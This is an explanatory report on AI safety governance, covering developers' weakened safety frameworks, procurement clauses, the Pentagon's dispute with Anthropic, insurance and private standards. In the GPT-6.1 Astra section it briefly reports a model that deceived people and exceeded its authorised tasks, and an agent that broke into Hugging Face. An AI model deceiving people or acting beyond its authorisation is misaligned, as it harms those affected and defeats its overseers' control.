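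The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. This commitment had three indicators, on cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. The 16 companies earned only about eight of the 48 possible points, and 11 of them earned none. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have excellent security and keep the details from potential thieves, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models. But the public can't tell whether a company that discloses little has good security. Even a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things already.

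Compliance with the Seoul commitments of 2024 was easier to judge, because companies had to publish a safety framework by a summit in February 2025. The Midas Project checked the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. Most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

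Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based partly on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. All 12 policies in METR's comparison describe how the company can update them, but only nine specify how often it will evaluate its models.

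### Changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central promise was to stop training more capable models if the company lacked safeguards to match their dangers. Anthropic first weakened a smaller part of the policy. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, which no longer required protection against some insiders with access to systems that handle the model's weights.

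In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It still said it would delay development in some circumstances, such as when it was ahead of its rivals and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

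Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. This leakage argument has some force, because customers and researchers could have moved to developers with weaker safeguards if Anthropic had paused alone. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause alone is easy to make while the dangerous models are years away, and becomes very hard to keep just when it would start to matter. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames the system more than the people. When companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, competition will predictably weaken the rules.

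In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework formally tracks and said it would deal with that risk through other policies.

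Axios reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes "moving the goalposts". Under SB 53, a large developer in California may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not meet the company's own standards (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

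OpenAI gave up a planned release while preparing to sell shares, which is stronger evidence of restraint than any published policy. A developer can evidently keep to an expensive standard even when no law sets the threshold. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back, though. One of its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the European Commission had since spoken publicly of recalling models. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, especially for businesses that give it access to their files. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers that customers would never notice, such as a model's ability to help with a pathogen.

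Outsiders also could not have enforced the standard. They knew that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed because OpenAI and the press told them. If OpenAI had released the model and kept the results to itself, campaigners would have had no missed deadline or missing document to cite. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the public has to rely largely on the company's account of how much the model had improved.

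### Which demands outsiders can check

| Demand | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy by a set date | Whether it appeared on time | Whether staff follow it |
| Publish test results with each new model | Whether the results appeared, and which tests they cover | Which results the company left out, and how hard its testers tried |
| Add an independent director or end a donation | Appointments and official filings | How much either changes decisions inside the company |
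| Protect model weights from theft | Very little, unless an auditor inspects the systems | Most of the actual protections |
| Stop if a model becomes too dangerous | Whether the company released the model | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and whether training continued |

The demands that outsiders can check most easily are mostly about documents, appointments and money. They are the closest AI equivalent of "no cages", and developers can often meet them with little effort. Reducing the most severe risks would take demands about training runs, security and test results, which only the company can see.

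Campaigners can get around part of this problem by demanding that a developer give access to someone who can inspect its models. For example, they could ask the developer to give a named evaluator four weeks with every new frontier model before launch, and to let the evaluator publish its findings and say whether it got the access it needed. Anyone could check whether the evaluator had confirmed by launch day that it got this access. The demand would not stop a dangerous release, but the developer would have to decide whether to launch knowing that the evaluator could publish what it had found.

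## Government purchasing conditions

A government that buys AI can write demands into its contracts, such as four weeks of outside testing before launch. Unlike campaigners, who can only embarrass a developer that breaks its promise, the government can withhold payment, cancel the order or sue.

### How a condition binds a supplier

The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells the US Department of Veterans Affairs a document analysis tool that runs on another company's AI model. The department can set a condition on eligibility, for instance by considering only bidders that show it their safety test results. The contract then requires the winner to keep meeting that condition. Because the company doesn't control the model, the contract may also include a flow-down, a requirement to put the same terms into its agreements with suppliers. An audit right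 lets the department check that everyone is complying. If they aren't, the department can suspend the tool, terminate the contract and, in serious cases, bar the seller from future work.

Flow-down works badly when the supplier is much bigger than the contractor. The company in the example uses the model under a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate, so it can't make the model's developer comply, even if it has promised the department that the developer will. The developer has a reason to comply only if many contractors threaten to switch models or if agencies buy from it directly.

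Large companies dislike flow-down too. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use, asked for comments on a draft AI clause. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia objected that the draft would have given publishers of open models duties over government data they might never receive.

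### When a condition reaches other customers

A purchasing condition applies only to what the government buys, but it can also change what other customers get, because one product is often cheaper to maintain than two. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which limited how much power an idle machine could draw. The US government was the world's largest buyer of computers, and manufacturers soon built a power-saving mode into most of the machines they sold to the public too.

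Let G be a supplier's yearly profit from a government contract before the cost of meeting the condition. Let k be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate government version, and d the yearly cost of giving every customer the version the government wants, including any sales this loses. The supplier takes the contract if

G > min(k, d)

and gives all its customers the same version if d is less than k.

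Suppose a government contract brings an AI supplier $50 million a year, and making a separate version for the government costs $20 million (these numbers are invented). If the government wants a permanent record of everything an agent does, and adding this for all customers costs $5 million, the supplier adds it for everyone because that is cheaper than making a separate version. But if the government wants the model to answer questions that most companies would prefer it to refuse, and selling that model to everyone would lose the supplier $100 million of other business, the supplier makes a separate version for the government.

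Suppose the government accepts a new model only after two months of outside tests. Delaying the launch for everyone could cost a company of OpenAI's size more than $400 million, so the developer would launch for the public immediately and deliver the government's copy two months later. The tests might find a problem that the developer fixes for everyone, but the public would have been using the faulty model until then. Government conditions spread to the public's version most easily when they cost the developer little, which isn't true of many precautions against the gravest risks.

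Developers can vary their terms of use even more easily than their models, since this mostly takes different contract wording. Anthropic already had looser terms for national security customers when its dispute with the Pentagon began.

### The federal clause on AI

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy until the agency withdraws it or adopts a formal rule, as Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Officials can also add it to existing contracts.

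According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or an agent, that handles government data and has a large language model as a material feature. It does not cover AI that contractors use only inside their own companies. The clause overrides a supplier's policies or terms of service where they conflict. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation.

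Two of its provisions could help with safety. The first lets the government run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. The second requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output more biased, or reduces its performance or truthfulness.

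Testing makes AI less of a credence good, because the government no longer has to take the developer's word for how the model behaves. But the government runs these tests after it has bought the product, which is too late to influence the launch. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also did not require the agency to disclose its test methods, and it let the agency choose whether to share the results, even with the supplier. Keeping tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to pass them, but secret tests don't help a bank choose the safer model.

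The March draft also gave contractors seven days after identifying a change to report it, so agencies could be using the weaker version before they heard about it.

The clause requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively, but otherwise it has little to do with how developers build their models. A developer can meet that requirement without checking, before release, whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and without protecting the model's weights from theft. Much of the rest of the clause protects government data. The June draft, for example, barred suppliers from training models on that data, which keeps it confidential but doesn't make the models safer.

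GSA backed down substantially from its first draft. The March version gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that version, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The supplier would therefore have had to remove any separate filter that enforced its own rules, but could presumably have kept refusals that the model had learned in training.

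After strong objections from industry, GSA narrowed the licence in June to the purposes of each contract and the features the supplier already sold commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Other provisions changed as well:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Language models the government buys that handle its data, including those in document and productivity tools |
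| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must make the most use they can of American models | Limits on foreign control remain, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Political content | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | No "ideological dogmas", without the example | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same as March | At any time |
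| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the model | No cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause is easier for suppliers in most respects, but it gives the government more freedom to suspend a model. This could be useful if a model proved dangerous, though an official could also use it against a supplier for other reasons.

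### California's order

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. It gave state officials 120 days to propose new contracting standards for AI companies. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, companies would have to attest to their policies and explain their safeguards on three subjects:

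- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content
- models that display bias, or lack the technology to prevent it
- violations of civil rights and free speech

The order also lets California approve suppliers independently of the federal government. The state could still buy from a company even if the federal government blacklisted it for insisting on safeguards.

An attestation is a company's own description of its conduct. It gives the state grounds for enforcement if the description is false, but it doesn't show how a model behaves, which the tests under GSA's clause might. None of the three subjects covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

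The 120-day period ended in July. The order itself contained nothing for companies to sign, and a proposal binds vendors only once agencies write it into their tenders and contracts. Newsom has relied on SB 53 instead for the most serious risks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic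 refused on 26 February.

The administration then went beyond ending the contract. President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

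The Pentagon relied on two statutes. One of them, section 3252 of the defence code, is about sabotage by an adversary, and government lawyers conceded in court that its effect was narrow. It kept Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor on certain sensitive systems, but a contractor could still use Claude to help write software for those systems.

Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement security law, is broader. It covers interference by any person, adversary or not, and bars contractors from using the banned supplier's products to perform a covered contract, even if they never deliver those products to the government. Contractors must make reasonable inquiries into their own operations, report any use they find within three business days, and submit a plan to deal with it within ten.

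#### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon's central point was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to Eastman's (2026) *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. The worry is reasonable because commanders who build a model into their planning need to know that it will work when they need it, and voters cannot change a company's usage policy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also complained that the department had depended on a single AI supplier for its classified systems. He said in May that it would "never again" do so, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

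The best argument for Anthropic's limits is that "lawful" can permit a great deal where the law is older than the technology. For example, OpenAI's critics worried about the data that brokers sell, which a capable model could search on a scale that human analysts never could.

These arguments support the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. They give much less support to Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, since a company that sells trucks to the Pentagon doesn't endanger a military operation by using Claude for its payroll.

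#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under section 4713. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media orders on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public advocacy on AI safety, and had denied it due process. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude by lawful means.

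Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August 2026, this time on the merits. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". In her view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, even if this makes the Pentagon distrust it.

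The appeals court in Washington reached a different result on section 4713, upholding that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

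The statutes are worded differently, which helps explain how Anthropic could win one case and lose the other. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but they don't support a general ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies have kept buying from Anthropic. On 27 October, while the company's legal battle with the Pentagon continued, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives them a 40% discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

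### Buyers who want fewer limits

A purchasing condition serves whatever aims the buyer has. Frazier's proposal for federal contracts assumes the government wants safer models, but the Pentagon used its contracts to demand fewer restrictions. GSA's March draft would have extended a similar demand to civilian agencies' contracts. GSA published the draft on 6 March, the same day the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as part of the draft's background. The draft also included the seven-day notice of weaker safeguards. If GSA had kept both provisions, suppliers would have had to report some changes that made their models less safe and also to stop refusing requests for reasons of their own.

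Politics has also influenced the conditions. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which is why the drafts mentioned ideological dogmas. The final clause leaves out most of this language, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left officials a little room to compel a vendor to act, though much less than before.

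A buyer who wants fewer limits also has an easier task than one who wants more. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier to replace Anthropic, and it found OpenAI within hours. A government that wants to prevent an AI-assisted cyberattack gains much less by finding one careful supplier, because an attacker can use another developer's model. It would have to get every developer of a sufficiently capable model to take the same precautions, including those that don't sell to governments.

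Suppliers can resist purchasing conditions that weaken safety as well as those that strengthen it. The companies that opposed GSA's drafts warned that they might sell to agencies through other channels, and GSA conceded several points. Their resistance helped protect suppliers' safety policies from the March draft, but they would probably resist an expensive safety condition just as strongly.

### How much revenue governments control

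Frazier expected developers to accept conditions because federal contracts are so lucrative, but the known amounts are small beside the developers' total sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been 0.3% of that revenue. The share was larger in February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, because the company was smaller.

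Civilian agencies have paid very little for Claude and Gemini. Until the end of October, Anthropic offered them Claude for $1 per user, while Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini. The companies were presumably hoping for larger sales later. Anthropic's new agreement charges agencies for what they use, which could bring in more, but it has no minimum purchase. GSA therefore can't offer Anthropic guaranteed business in return for a safeguard.

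California's leverage is also limited because a purchasing condition works only through what the state government itself spends on AI. The governor's office points out that the state has the world's fourth-largest economy, but most purchases by its companies and residents fall outside such a condition.

A government has some advantages over consumers. It can test what it buys, so a developer that breaks a condition is more likely to be caught. It can also withdraw all its business at once, so the developer can't count on keeping most of its government users.

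The Pentagon put far more than $200 million at risk by targeting Anthropic's dealings with other businesses. Amazon and Google both hold Pentagon cloud contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power. If Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had taken full effect, it could have cut Anthropic off from much of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. Judge Lin blocked the ban. A private customer could not have issued such an order, because it relied on the state's power over contractors rather than on the Pentagon's spending on Claude. Anthropic refused the new terms despite the threat, and OpenAI signed a contract without facing one.

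## Conditions set by business customers and insurers

Businesses bring in most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, and they have better reasons than consumers to examine what they buy. Paying lawyers and security engineers to question the supplier is worthwhile for a contract worth millions, but not for a $20 subscription.

A business may also have to pay for what its AI does. Air Canada, for example, lost CAD 812 over false information from its chatbot (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). According to the reinsurance brokers Hill and Pocock, courts and regulators increasingly hold the company that uses an AI system responsible, while the vendor's contract often caps what the vendor will pay. However, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in the filing for its share sale (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case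 AI disaster could be too big*).

This liability makes a company care about mistakes that hurt its own customers, but gives it no particular reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a hospital.

### Can markets price AI risk?

Tomei and colleagues describe four ways for markets to reward careful developers. Insurers can charge more for riskier systems, auditors can check what developers say about themselves, buyers can make safety standards a condition of purchase, and investors can examine a company's risks before investing (due diligence). All four depend on the standardised disclosures that Tomei and colleagues call for.

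Two of their examples show markets reacting to problems that were already public. Zoom hired outside security firms and introduced end-to-end encryption after its weak security came under scrutiny during the pandemic. BP's investors demanded fuller disclosure after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion and at one point cut its market value by 55%. The BP example shows investors punishing a disaster, but it doesn't show that they had pressed the company to prevent one. If an AI disaster were large enough, a correction afterwards would be too late.

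Poor information can also push a market in either direction. Tomei and colleagues express a buyer's aversion to risk as

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here I measures how much less the buyer knows than the seller, and λ₀ is the buyer's aversion to risk when it knows as much as the seller. Ignorance makes the buyer more cautious if s is positive and more reckless if s is negative. The bank in the earlier example, with a λ of 0.5, would pay $1 million more for a system whose returns had a standard deviation $2 million lower. If λ₀ is 0.5 and I is 1, the bank would pay about $1.6 million more for the safer system with an s of 0.5, but only about $0.6 million more with an s of −0.5. Tomei and colleagues think that firms underestimate risk during periods of hype, so a negative s may be closer to present conditions. The bank also has to be able to tell which system is safer, which is difficult because AI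 models are partly credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them.

### What a private standard asks of AI suppliers

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that business buyers can ask their suppliers to meet. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Auditors examine the supplier's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and the agents face thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC. Since June 2026, certified suppliers have been able to display a mark in a security registry run by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

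| Type of requirement | Failures it is meant to prevent | Who mostly bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Leaks of confidential data | The buyer and its customers |
| Reliability and security | False answers, harmful outputs, unsafe use of software tools, hidden instructions that hijack an agent | The buyer and its customers |
| Catastrophic risk | Help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Mostly people outside the sale |

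AIUC-1 has a principle on catastrophic misuse, but most of the standard concerns data protection, reliability and security. The US government's contract clause has a similar emphasis. One would expect these priorities from buyers who are protecting themselves.

The certificate also covers an agent, whose seller often did not develop the model inside it. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters, and none of them is among the nine developers in the Safety Index. A test of Intercom's customer service agent can show whether it gives customers false answers, but not whether the model's developer protects the weights from theft or looked for dangerous capabilities before release.

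AIUC has a conflict of interest as well. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares it to the credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives them an incentive to test properly, but only for failures that lead to insurance claims, and only up to the amount the policy covers.

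### How an insurer influences its customers

Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of a $20 million claim over its AI agent, and testing the agent would halve this chance at a cost of $150,000 a year (invented numbers). Testing reduces the expected annual loss from $400,000 to $200,000, so an uninsured company should do it. If the company is fully insured and the insurer can verify the tests, the insurer can lower the premium by up to $200,000, so the company can still gain by testing. Otherwise, the company pays the same premium whether or not it tests and saves $150,000 by not testing, a loss of care that economists call moral hazard.

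Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, monitor the customer's conduct, require certain precautions, or refuse to pay customers who break the policy's terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, but he also covers cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

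American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to Allen. Cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less for stronger safeguards, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. In both cases insurers knew, or could learn from claims, which precautions reduce losses.

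### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Most AI insurance hasn't reached that stage. In November 2025 the press reported that W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen notes that under this wording the insurer could refuse to pay even if the person suing had only alleged that AI was involved. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

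Many insurers are using standard wording from ISO, an organisation that drafts policy forms for the American industry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes ISO's three exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

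More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so how many businesses have lost cover will become clear only as policies come up for renewal.

An exclusion puts some pressure on a business, which must now bear the loss itself or use less AI. But a company that tests its agent thoroughly loses its cover just as a careless one does, and the developer doesn't learn what it would have to change to get the cover back. Allen describes this as regulation by withdrawal.

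Some specialist insurers offer cover for AI risks, with conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants how they govern their use of AI, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. These policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

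### Losses larger than the company

Insurers normally rely on losses being limited in size and mostly independent of one another. Unlike a warehouse fire, a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the cost of a typical AI failure.

Frontier developers already face claims larger than their insurance cover. OpenAI had at most about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, Sellers reported.

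Companies also have too little reason to prevent a loss they couldn't pay for. Lawyers call such companies judgment-proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with assets of $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that a $3 billion precaution would remove the danger for a year. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

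Ordinary insurance hardly changes this calculation. An insurer that covers the first $300 million has an expected loss of $300,000, so it can't discount the premium by more than that for a $3 billion precaution. It also pays the same amount whether the damage is $300 million or $10 trillion.

Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Each developer would then help pay for the others' risks, so it would want those risks reduced. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk. The mandate would be a supply-side rule, and Trout accepts that such insurance is unlikely to develop without a mandate.

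Allen prefers a federal scheme for recognising well-managed AI systems, along with a government backstop that would share catastrophic losses with insurers, as the United States already does for terrorism. The backstop could make insurers willing to offer more cover. But if taxpayers bear the largest losses, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent them, so the conditions for getting this protection would be very important.

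### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Private standards have a longer record in other industries. The chemical industry's reputation collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association did not require outside checks and had expelled no one for failing to comply.

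In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

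Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found that membership helped. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

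From 2005 the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. However, there is evidence that membership in the programme reduced accidents before certification began.

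An outside audit can therefore achieve little if the standard is weak. Responsible Care's codes required companies to have certain procedures, so a plant could follow them and still pollute as much as before. AIUC-1 has an advantage here because its auditors test how agents behave as well as reading the supplier's policies.

King and Lenox contrasted the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, which had a reputation for reducing accident risk. The institute could report its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

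### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, the companies that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land. The cutoff date was later set at July 2008. Before the agreement, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Afterwards almost none did, even though the area planted with soy more than tripled, according to Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

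In its first ten years, the moratorium reduced deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares. Some of the clearing may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado savanna, but Rausch and colleagues consider it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted. Their research received funding from WWF, whose Brazilian branch defended the moratorium in court, but the 35% figure comes from an earlier study.

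The agreement had a simple rule and a shared system that monitored individual farms, so no trader could gain by checking farms less carefully than its competitors. A farmer who cleared forest lost access to nearly all the main buyers, and the land stayed ineligible indefinitely. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because farmers could expand onto at least 9.7 million hectares of already cleared land.

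Farmers' organisations objected that the moratorium was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land (Mongabay, 2025). Rausch and colleagues reply that most of the clearing after 2008 was illegal anyway, and that farmers covered by the moratorium received about the same prices as farmers nearby. This suggests that the average soy farmer lost little, but it doesn't address the complaint that private companies had taken away something the law allowed.

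Brazilian states passed laws based on that complaint. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies in the moratorium, and the Supreme Court allowed this in April 2025, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (2025). Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws, according to Valor International. In August 2025 the competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 exporters over the joint refusal to buy. It also ordered them to suspend the moratorium, but a federal court blocked the order.

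On 5 January 2026 the traders' association announced that it was leaving the Soy Moratorium, and large companies such as Cargill and Bunge gave up their commitments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). In August the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising it were constitutional, the Associated Press (2026) reported. CADE then closed its case, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The traders may therefore renew the agreement, but they would lose tax incentives. Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the moratorium will lead to another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that.

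### Could AI buyers organise a similar refusal?

The soy traders succeeded where Responsible Care failed because they could detect a breach, punish it by refusing to buy, and leave the seller with few other customers. OpenAI alone has more than two million business customers, so no small group of them accounts for 90% of its sales.

Cloud companies may be the nearest equivalent to the traders. Many businesses get their AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which could jointly refuse to offer any model that a named outside evaluator had not tested for dangerous capabilities. But all three have a financial interest in frontier developers' success, and a developer could still sell directly to its customers. A joint refusal might also lead to a competition case like the one in Brazil.

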